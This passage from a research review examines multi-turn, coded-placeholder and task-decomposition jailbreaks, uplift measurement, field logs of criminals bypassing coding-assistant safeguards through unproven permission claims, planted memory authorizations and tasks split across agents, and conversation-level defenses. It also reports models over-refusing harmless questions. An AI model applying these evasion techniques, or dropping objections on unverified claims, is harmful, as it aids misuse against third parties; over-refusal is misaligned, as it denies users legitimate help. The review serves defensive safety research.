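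It is also uncertain whether stronger models lose less performance when text arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave models harmless tasks either in one message or in installments over several turns. Performance was 30% to 40% lower on average with installments, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 lost as much as far smaller models did. Joining the installments into one message avoided most of the loss, so missing information can't explain it.

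But those tasks may be harder to follow than a coded request. When requirements arrive one at a time, a model can start on an answer before it has them all. With a short code, it has nothing to answer until the last message, and by then it has every definition. In Fu and colleagues' control test, GPT-OSS-20B worked out at least 95% of fragmented harmless requests, which also suggests that decoding a short code is no longer very difficult. However, that test put the fragments in one long context, not in separate turns.

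### Questions that refer back

For CoSafe, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each of 1,400 plain harmful questions into a short dialogue whose last question refers back to earlier turns with a word such as "it" instead of a code. They gave both versions to five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and a separate classifier labeled the replies.

| Model | Harmful replies to the plain question | Harmful replies in the dialogue | Reported "attack success" |
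|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9% | 11.0% | 30.5% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |

Harmful replies rose substantially for LLaMA2 and Alpaca, rose somewhat for ChatGLM3, barely changed for Mistral, and fell by more than two-thirds for LLaMA3.

The headline figure of 56% for LLaMA2 is the share of questions for which GPT-4 gave the reply a lower harmlessness score in the dialogue. The share of harmful replies was 39.4%. A drop from 10 to 9 would count towards the 56% even if both replies were safe, and a rise in another dialogue wouldn't offset it. LLaMA3's average harmlessness score rose from 6.84 to 7.36.

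For Alpaca, even the direction of the change depends on the grader. The classifier found many more harmful replies in the dialogues, but the average harmlessness score GPT-4 assigned rose from 4.37 to 5.23. LLaMA2's helpfulness score fell from 7.76 to 3.64, so the dialogues seem to have made its answers worse in general as well as less safe.

CoSafe also doesn't hold the content fixed, because its dialogues add information that the plain questions lack. Yu and colleagues suggest that this information sometimes helped models avoid an unsafe answer. They checked 50 of the rewritten questions and found 3 in which the meaning had drifted or the attack had weakened. The results show that safety on a plain question doesn't predict safety in a natural conversation on the same subject, but they can't separate the effect of the turns from the effect of the added text.

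### Larger paired tests

Broomfield and colleagues returned to word substitution, sending the same text either in one message or over several turns. They tested five of the models from the earlier study and asked for answers in a letter cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil. They ran each prompt three times and counted it as a success if any run scored above zero on StrongREJECT. The table gives success rates for one message and then for several turns.

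| Model | Cipher answers | Welsh answers | Tamil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% → 27% | 61% → 30% | 32% → 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% → 40% | 84% → 72% | 33% → 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% → 21% | 11% → 8% | 36% → 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% → 43% | 48% → 14% | 12% → 8% |
| GPT-4 Preview | 42% → 48% | 58% → 4% | 19% → 3% |

Spreading the request over several turns had a higher success rate in 4 of the 15 comparisons and a lower one in 11. The average success rate across all 15 fell from 37% to 26%. For cipher answers alone, it rose from 33% to 36%, about the same difference that Gibbs and colleagues found overall.

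The largest differences are too large to be chance. The attack's success rate against GPT-4 with Welsh answers fell from 58% to 4%, and the standard errors in these tests were at most 8 points. But a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer, because StrongREJECT gives a zero both when a model refuses and when it fails to decode the request. A model that has to decode a request spread over many messages and then answer in Welsh has many chances to make a mistake. The scoring rule also raises the success rate of whichever format produces more variable answers, since one success in three runs counts as a success.

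Together, the three studies support testing both formats more than they support treating multi-turn requests as more dangerous. Splitting the text raised Claude 3 Sonnet's success rate by 14 points with cipher answers and lowered it by 12 points with Welsh ones, so a single average for "multi-turn attacks" would hide both effects. CoSafe's results also go in opposite directions for two generations of the same model family.

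### Newer models

Recent comparisons disagree as well, and the reason seems to be how plainly the earlier messages reveal what is going on.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, studied how well six current models look after users in distress. Three mental health support workers defined a good response for each of nine scenarios. Each scenario added five hints from the user of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse to the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, either all in the message at turn 21 or spread over the conversation.

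Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the hints appeared together, but 3% to 6% of the time when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. In an earlier test that Peart and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same messages either combined into one prompt or as a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of the single prompts and 50.0% of the conversations.

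Nobody in these tests was trying to get around a safeguard, and the models had to notice a problem, not refuse a request. Recency may also explain part of the gap, since hints in the latest message are newer than hints from ten turns ago. Still, the results show that several current models often miss, or fail to act on, a meaning they have to put together from earlier messages, and a coded request depends on the same weakness.

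Earlier turns made most models more cautious about cybersecurity requests. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 75 real questions to eight models, both directly and after a fixed dialogue that moved from an explanation to a limited demonstration. One-third of the questions were harmless, one-third ambiguous and one-third high-risk. Full compliance fell from 74.2% when the questions were asked directly to 57.2% after the dialogue, with 147 answers moving away from full compliance and 45 moving toward it. Compliance fell in six models and rose in the other two, both versions of GPT-5.6.

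Part of the drop was overcaution, since compliance with the harmless questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180. But the dialogues stated the original request openly, so each turn gave the model more evidence about what the user wanted. Of the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. A history that shows the user's purpose can therefore help a model refuse. In a coded request, the history contains the purpose only in pieces, which the model must put together using the definitions.

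*M2S* (2025) took jailbreaks that human testers had written as conversations and converted each into a single prompt. The single-prompt versions succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. The separate turns were evidently unnecessary once someone had found the right wording, although they may have helped the testers find it.

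The effect of extra turns can also come almost entirely from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested seven categories of attack on AI agents that authorize payments, at three middle levels of difficulty. Across all categories, successes rose from 10 in about 38,000 single-turn attempts to 130 in about 36,000 multi-turn attempts. One category accounted for most of the increase, rising from 1 success to 112, while the other six combined rose from 9 to 18.

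### More turns or more tries?

The largest reported advantages for multi-turn attacks come from studies that didn't hold the content fixed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated single-turn attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. This was an important warning about how developers tested their models, but the attacker changed along with the number of turns. Skilled people might also have beaten the automated attacks with single prompts. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports an advantage for multi-turn attacks, but a different attack generator wrote its single-turn prompts, which had the same harmful goals but different wording.

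Repeated tries are a subtler problem. An attacker who can send five messages may have five chances to get a harmful answer, while the single-turn attacker in the comparison has one. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies, reports 86% success within five turns and 35% in one. If a single prompt works 35% of the time and five tries are independent, at least one will work

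1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88%

of the time. Five fresh attempts could therefore match the multi-turn result without any help from the conversation.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Five fresh tries would therefore probably succeed less than 88% of the time, and the conversation may have contributed something. On the other hand, refusals that stay in the conversation can make a retry less likely to succeed than a fresh start. When Yang and colleagues added made-up earlier refusals of the same request to the history, compliance with ambiguous cybersecurity questions fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. The comparison in *AutoAdv* can't separate these effects because it doesn't equalize the number of tries.

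In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to how many studies score conversations. Counting an attack as successful when any of ten replies is harmful gives the multi-turn attacker something like ten attempts. The error grows when an automated judge decides after each reply whether to stop, because such judges are not fully consistent and the attack tends to stop at a reply the judge has wrongly marked as harmful. Feng and colleagues therefore use only the final reply for their main results.

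The timing of successes also suggests that some multi-turn attacks hardly need the later turns. In the five-turn attacks of *PsychJail* (2026), the median success came on the first turn, and the average was between turns 1.20 and 1.37 for every model tested. A high success rate for a five-turn attack can therefore be mostly a single-turn result, although the attacker's training rewarded early success, so this doesn't show that later turns are useless in general. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where one AI agent learned to manipulate another, peak success during training was similar with one turn (73.1%) and with up to three (77.4%).

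*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the budget and scoring matter. It tests five published multi-turn attacks under common conditions, without a single-turn comparison. Against GPT-5, the attacks succeeded 24% to 81% of the time with their original judges and original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges. With at most 10 exchanges, no restarts, and a requirement that three judges agree, the range was 8% to 25%. The ranking also changed. The attack that originally scored highest fell from 81% to 11%, while the one that scored lowest fell only from 24% to 18% and moved up to second place.

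*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that success in one attempt, success in many attempts and success over several turns are different quantities that should not be combined into a single measure of a model's robustness. It recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting results both per attempt and cumulatively. A fair test of whether spreading a request over several turns matters would also give the single-turn attacker as many tries as the multi-turn attacker and use the same judge for both.

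Extra tries don't explain the results for coded requests, because the definitions contain no harmful request and so a longer conversation doesn't give the attacker more chances at a harmful answer. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, and Broomfield and colleagues ran each version three times. For a coded request, the three-point gap in the first study is therefore a better guide to what the turns add than the 51-point gap in *AutoAdv*, even though the first study used older models and a small sample.

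## How much do attackers gain by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts?

Splitting a harmful task into parts helps most against models that refuse the whole task and also resist other jailbreaks. In one test, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of dangerous biology questions when asked directly, while an attacker who split the questions up got 50.6% right. The gain is smaller than those figures suggest, because the attacker could have answered some of the questions correctly without GPT-5.

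### A formal definition

Let X be a harmful task that a guarded model S refuses. In a decomposition attack, the attacker writes parts x₁ to xₙ, collects the answers yᵢ = S(xᵢ), and combines them with some procedure C:

Y = C(y₁, …, yₙ)

Y achieves X, but no part of Y achieves X alone or looks harmful by itself. In the surprise-party example, X is the party and C is whatever the host does with the three answers.

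*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has a strong commercial model with safeguards and a weak open model, W. W will help with anything but lacks the knowledge to do the task. W splits the task, the strong model answers the parts, and W combines the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt introduced this kind of attack in 2024.

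Whether a part looks harmless depends on who judges it. In these tests, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so splitting often failed to produce requests that these models would accept.

### Uplift

An attack success rate doesn't show how much the guarded model contributed. Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift, which for a set of tasks T is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

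Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak unguarded model completes alone. If an attack succeeds on 60% of tasks and the weak model completes 55% alone, the uplift is only 5 points.

Easy benchmarks can't measure uplift because r_weak is already high on them. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models Brown and colleagues tested scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a widely used safety test. A stronger model could add less than 20 points to those scores.

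WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, is a poor test of task splitting because it gives attackers almost no refusals to get around. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. A useful test needs tasks that a weak model fails and that a strong model refuses but could do if it didn't refuse.

The guarded model can provide uplift even if it has no more knowledge than the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has an unguarded copy of the same model but can run it at only one token per second, while the developer's servers produce a hundred. The developer may also have connected its copy to tools or private data.

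### Fifty biology questions

To build a test that meets these conditions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if it passed three filters:

- DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer, which then counted as the correct one.
- Safety-trained Claude models refused the question.
- Weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

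The agreement filter left 4,042 questions, and the refusal filter left 1,227. The last filter and the removal of near-duplicates left 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

Every attack could make up to twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The jailbreaks included Crescendo, which escalates gradually, and three that try to get the answer from a single prompt. In the improved version of the decomposition attack, the weak model had practiced splitting harmless questions and split each question into more parts.

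| Guarded model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best of the four jailbreaks | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
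| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Decomposition clearly beat the best jailbreak on only two of the seven models, o3 and GPT-5. On GPT-4o and both Claude models, the difference was at most about three percentage points, and each of the 50 questions is worth two points. Jailbreaks did better on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered most of the questions correctly when asked directly.

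The GPT-5 results matter most for the future because developers are trying to make models that resist jailbreaks. GPT-5 resisted all four jailbreaks far better than any other model tested, but attackers using decomposition still got correct answers to about half the questions.

Splitting a problem into steps can also improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to safety. Brown and colleagues tested for this effect on the ordinary WMDP questions, which models don't refuse, and found that splitting them lowered accuracy. The gains on the refused questions therefore come from obtaining answers the guarded model would otherwise refuse to give.

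### How much of the 50.6% is uplift?

Each question appears to have four options, as in the published examples, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-5's scores of 1.3% and 13.0% are lower because refusals count as wrong answers. In the decomposition attack, the weak model chooses an option at the end even if GPT-5 has refused every part, so the attack's score includes lucky guesses.

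When Qwen2.5-7B did all the steps itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5's answers therefore added roughly 20 points, much less than the 49-point difference between asking directly and splitting the task. The comparison with Crescendo also needs adjusting, because an attacker who used Crescendo and guessed whenever GPT-5 refused could have scored up to about 35% (13% plus a quarter of the remaining 87%). That would cut decomposition's lead from 38 points to about 16.

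The baseline is also low by design, because the filter had removed questions that Qwen2.5-7B usually got right. Brown and colleagues tried four much stronger open models in its place, with less tuning of the attack. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly both alone and when it split them up for GPT-5, so the uplift was zero. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model, the uplift was 12 points for Qwen3-235B and 20 for Qwen2.5-72B.

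Llama-3.1-405B gained more, rising from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but refusals had lowered its starting score, so it wasn't really an unguarded baseline. Qwen3's score may be too high because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. Even so, the uplift from any guarded model should shrink as open models improve, so a developer can't treat a 2025 estimate as a fixed property of its model.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real attacker would have to do. In the test, the attacker starts with four candidate answers, one of them correct, and can ask about each in turn, as some of the published examples do. A real attacker has no such list and has to work out which questions to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the practical work. The answer key is based on agreement between three models and was not checked by biologists. Still, across ten models, scores on the 50 questions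 closely tracked scores on other biology tests (rank correlation 0.94).

On the 15 cybersecurity questions the uplift was generally more modest, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Agents that carry out the parts

Agents are language models that can use tools such as databases and email, so researchers can use them to test whether an attacker can get a whole task done. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a test environment with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. Almost half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

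The researchers wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. GPT-4o wrote task descriptions from these outlines and, in a separate stage, split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. The agent received the parts one at a time, with its conversation history cleared after each, so only changes to files, databases and other services carried over.

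Three guard models (classifiers that screen text for harm) classified 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts as harmless when given each part without the rest of the task. Such a filter would still interfere with some attacks, because an attack has several parts. If it flagged 3% of parts independently, it would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). The true figure is probably lower, since the flagged parts may cluster in the same tasks.

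Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents. The six built on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3 behaved similarly, while the one built on Qwen3-Coder-30B refused much less from the start. The researchers counted a task as completed only if the final result passed every check.

| | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3% to 96.4% | 23.8% |
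| Refused at least one part | 5.5% to 16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed the task in parts | 42.7% to 68.3% | 32.0% |

When an agent failed to finish a split task, the cause was usually a mistake in using the tools. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and attribute this to overthinking.

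The weak baseline was a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which a developer had removed the tendency to refuse. It attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none. The formula above therefore gives an uplift of 43 to 68 points for the six agents, but this overstates what the guarded models contribute.

The weak model never tried the tasks in parts, and smaller steps are easier. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 21% of the whole tasks and 33% of the split ones. Splitting therefore made the work easier as well as less likely to trigger a refusal, unlike in Brown and colleagues' test with WMDP questions.

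An 8-billion-parameter model is also a weak baseline. GLM-5.3 is an open model, and Brown and colleagues note that modest extra training can remove such models' safeguards. An attacker with an unguarded GLM-5.3 might complete many of these tasks without a guarded model's help. A fairer baseline would be the strongest available unguarded model, given the same parts.

Some DecompBench tasks come close to variable binding. One step saves a value to a file, and a later step refers to the value only by its place in that file. For example, one instruction might have an agent save a list of colleagues' birthdays, and the next might ask it to send a card to the third person on the list. The second instruction names nobody, but the agent can open the file and look up the name. The file stores the value here, as the conversation does in the birdhouse example. In both cases, a filter that receives only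 the later instruction can't see the value. A conversation-level monitor would have the same problem if it couldn't read the file.

### The loss of ability under disguise

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it would to an honest question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measures this loss directly for two attacks that scatter a request through a longer text and have the model disguise its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain form, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

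Guessing would score 25% on this test, so one attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other about half. A success rate that counts any cooperative reply would not show this loss. Because the two attacks differ so much, we can't assume that every disguise lowers the score by the same amount, and an attacker may be able to find one that lowers it less.

Neither attack used a code that readers could understand only from the earlier messages, so the loss in performance from using placeholders remains unmeasured. The loss may be fairly small for a short code, because the model can write the rest in normal English.

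Decomposition avoids this penalty because the guarded model only has to answer ordinary questions. Its losses come from splitting the task and recombining the answers, which the weaker model does in Brown and colleagues' setup. If a question leaves out an important condition, the answer can be accurate but useless.

### Where binding fits among multi-turn attacks

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", sorted 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods by how the attacker organizes the harmful goal. They use four groups, and a method can belong to several:

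- Dialogue escalation uses earlier turns to make a later request seem acceptable.
- Strategy refinement keeps the goal fixed and plans or revises the approach to it.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
- Session splitting divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers outside them.

Li and colleagues put decomposition in two of these groups. It counts as a kind of dialogue escalation when all the parts are in one conversation, and as session splitting when they are in different conversations. They make this distinction because a defender needs the full conversation to recognize the goal in the first case, and has to connect several conversations in the second.

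The review has no separate group for variable binding. Binding fits best under the review's "context manipulation" category, a branch of dialogue escalation in which earlier turns change how the model interprets a later one. However, most attacks in that branch make a request seem more acceptable, whereas a definition changes what the request means. The review also excludes attacks that fit in a single prompt, so it leaves out the early work on string variables and word substitution.

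Li and colleagues also tested whether escalation works because of how the attacker arranges the turns or just because there are more of them. They compared a direct request, repeated rewordings of the same request, and a conversation that moved gradually from safe topics to the harmful one. Against GPT-4o, the direct request had a success rate of 12%, repeated rewording 18% and the gradual conversation 71%. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%.

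This comparison is better evidence than most that the conversation itself has an effect, because the repeated requests also gave the attacker several tries. But those tries may have been less likely to succeed than fresh ones, since each came after a refusal that was still in the context.

A further experiment varied the questions leading up to the final request. Against Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful, compared with 48% when they came in random order and 46% when the attacker reused only mild questions. Random order worked just as well as increasing harmfulness against Mistral, and so did mild questions against two versions of Vicuna. Li and colleagues ran no such tests on session splitting, for which they found no suitable code, and none of their experiments isolates the effect of a coded request.

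### What attackers do in practice

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group. The group analyzed prompt logs from people who had used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for apparently criminal work. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a model's own safeguards are not enough.

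Attackers most often got around the safeguards with simple claims, such as that they owned the target system, or that the job was part of a security competition or a bug bounty program, in which companies pay people to find flaws. When the model described one operator's bulk email to old address lists as close to phishing, the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the service. The model dropped its objection, though the operator gave no proof. Other attackers wrote a blanket authorization into the assistant's stored memory, so that it applied to every later session.

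Cisco Talos also found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without human supervision, mostly against targets in Southeast Asia. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles and 15 numbered playbooks, so no agent had the whole objective (Mascellino, 2026, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*). Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

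Models did refuse in other cases. One repeatedly asked for evidence that the user had permission to test a company's systems. Another resisted helping a man build tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. A third attacker got almost no uplift from the guarded model, which refused, and switched to an uncensored model that did the work.

These logs can't show how often each method succeeds, because Talos reports no success rates and its collection isn't a random sample of attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed the material online by accident. Attackers who take care to disguise their requests may also be less likely to expose their logs, so the collection may underrepresent them.

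Earlier incidents fit the same pattern. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used models for each stage of fraudulent job applications, from cover letters to interview answers. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and smaller tasks for Claude Code.

Another of Brown and colleagues' examples is less clear. Before setting off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The attacker may have been looking for information, with no plan to get around a safeguard.

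### Cisco's own attack tests

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% across models for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts on Gemini 3 Pro (73% versus 18%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11% versus 2%), but less often on all three of Amazon's Nova models, including Nova Lite (29% versus 64%).

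The multi-turn attacks used several strategies, including role-play and Crescendo, so the totals don't measure the effect of splitting a task. Conley and Chang say their comparison is not causal. They deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. One change of settings, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the model's multi-turn rate from 88% to 43%.

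*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversation, which is escalation rather than decomposition or binding. Cisco doesn't appear to have published a technical report on this test, so readers can't check how many attempts failed or how useful the answers were.

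The headline of Constantin's article gives a success rate of 88%, the same as the highest figure in the May report. In that report, the figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off and covers many kinds of harmful request, so it doesn't measure the success rate for questions about biological weapons alone.

### Have real attackers used placeholders?

None of these accounts describes a criminal who gave a harmless word a harmful meaning in one message and relied on that meaning in another. Cisco Talos says it found no sophisticated encoding. The nearest case is Hephaestus, whose operators described the agents' work with neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. This is closer to euphemism than to binding, since someone who writes "check the door" to mean "break in" is using a milder phrase but hasn't defined a new meaning for the model to look up.

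*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that paid testers of an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards got models to use harmless words as placeholders for the names of sensitive chemicals in their answers. These testers had a reason to use a code because the classifiers were built to catch plain requests. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs, by contrast, could get what they wanted by saying they had permission.

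## How well do defenses that read the whole conversation detect the hidden request?

In published tests, the best defenses that read the whole conversation catch more than 90% of multi-turn attacks, but few of these tests include coded requests. In the most direct test on coded requests, the detector missed 4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless conversations. All the wrongly flagged conversations contained toxic words, so the detector may have been reacting to vocabulary more than to the meaning of the request.

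### Restoring the meaning before judging it

If a model would refuse a request in plain words, one defense is to put the request into plain words first. Broomfield and colleagues do this with their Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which works in four steps:

1. A rewriting model turns the input into a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The protected model answers the plain instruction, but the user doesn't receive this answer yet.
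3. A separate check decides whether the answer is a refusal.
4. If it is, the user receives the refusal. If not, the protected model answers the original input.

In the birdhouse example, the rewriter receives the three definitions and the request, and should produce "Write an academic paper". The model has no reason to refuse that, so it returns to the original conversation and answers it. If "birdhouse" stood for something dangerous, the plain instruction would name it, and ordinary refusal training would apply. The rewriter needs the whole conversation because, from the last message alone, it would produce a request for help with woodwork.

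This defense depends on accurate rewriting. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the protected model, because a weaker one could miss a hidden request that the protected model can decode. The plain version would then look harmless, and the model would answer the harmful original. Giving the user the answer to the plain version instead would avoid this, since a decoding mistake would produce a useless answer rather than a dangerous one. But the answers honest users receive would not account for any detail the rewriter left out.

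The main test used GPT-4o in both roles and hid the requests in pictures rather than conversations. One of the two attacks still resembled word substitution. It showed the model pairs of words as images, using a shared background color to indicate which word stood for which. The comparison system was NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses a language model to screen messages.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
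|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

Without GPT-4o's own refusals, the rewriting guardrail missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 6% of the harmless requests. If its misses were independent of GPT-4o's failures, about 6% of attacks would get past both (0.14 × 0.44), and about 6% did. This is encouraging, because a second safeguard adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the first. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 13% to 17%, but that difference is only about seven refusals across 90 harmless instructions in two formats. Any estimate of how well the guardrail would handle a code spread over several turns is an extrapolation from these results.

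The protected model can also do the rewriting itself, which takes fewer resources. Yu and colleagues tried this on the back-references in CoSafe by telling two small models to identify what the question referred to, rewrite the question accordingly and then answer. For comparison, they told the models only to make sure their answers were safe.

| Model and method | Harmful replies | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
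|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3, no defense | 13.5% | 7.99 |
| ChatGLM3, resolving references first | 9.7% | 7.32 |
| ChatGLM3, safety instruction | 9.1% | 7.53 |
| Mistral, no defense | 15.3% | 8.41 |
| Mistral, resolving references first | 12.9% | 7.55 |
| Mistral, safety instruction | 10.4% | 7.69 |

Resolving the reference reduced harmful replies, but the plain safety instruction reduced them more and reduced helpfulness less. The models may have understood the references all along and needed only encouragement to refuse. The opposite result would be more likely if they had been failing mainly because they didn't know what "it" meant.

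The loss of helpfulness is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues measured it on the attack questions, where refusing is the right response but lowers the score, and they attribute the drop to refusals. The 256-token cap on replies could also have lowered the score, because a model that uses some of those tokens to work out a reference has fewer left for its answer. The experiment included no harmless dialogues, so it can't show how much helpfulness honest users would lose.

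### Reading the binding from activations

A monitor with access to the model's activations could read the binding directly, without the rewriting. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds on the work on binding IDs to develop a tool for this. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations.

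The probe first uses small classifiers to identify which names and properties the tokens represent. It then compares those tokens within a "binding subspace", a part of the activations where words that belong together have similar values. In that subspace, Greg's activations resemble those for "nurse" but not those for "physicist", so the probe links Greg to "nurse". Probes trained on simple template sentences still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

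The result most relevant to safety is that the probes still recovered what a text said in three settings where the model gave wrong answers about it, including one where an injected instruction misled the model. A monitor might therefore recover what a user's words stand for even if the model's reply conceals it. In the birdhouse example, the ideal output would be something like Means(birdhouse, paper), which an ordinary filter could use to decode the last message.

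That application is speculative. The probes work with a fixed list of properties, but a user can redefine any word to mean anything. The experiments also covered facts about people, not new meanings for words. Even a perfect probe would only supply the definitions, and another component would still have to apply them to the request and judge the result.

### Guardrails in 2024

Gibbs and colleagues ran an early test of whether guardrails work better when given the conversation history. They tested NeMo Guardrails and a simpler judge of their own, each with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 as the underlying model. In one condition the guardrail received only the current message, and in the other it also received the conversation so far. An attack counted as blocked if the guardrail flagged any of its messages.

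| Guardrail | Split attacks let through, no history | Split attacks let through, with history | Single-prompt attacks let through | Harmless codes flagged | Harmless codes with toxic words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Own judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Own judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

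The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. With GPT-3.5, both guardrails let more attacks through when they had the history, even though it contained everything they needed to decode the request. With GPT-4, neither let any split attack through. NeMo's perfect score is very weak evidence that it can detect these attacks, because it also flagged 96.1% of the harmless conversations. The researchers' own judge flagged only 2.1% of those, so its perfect score is much stronger evidence.

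But the GPT-4 judge also stopped every attack when it had no conversation history. In that condition, it never received the definitions and the request together, so it can't have decoded the request. It must have detected the attacks from something in the individual messages.

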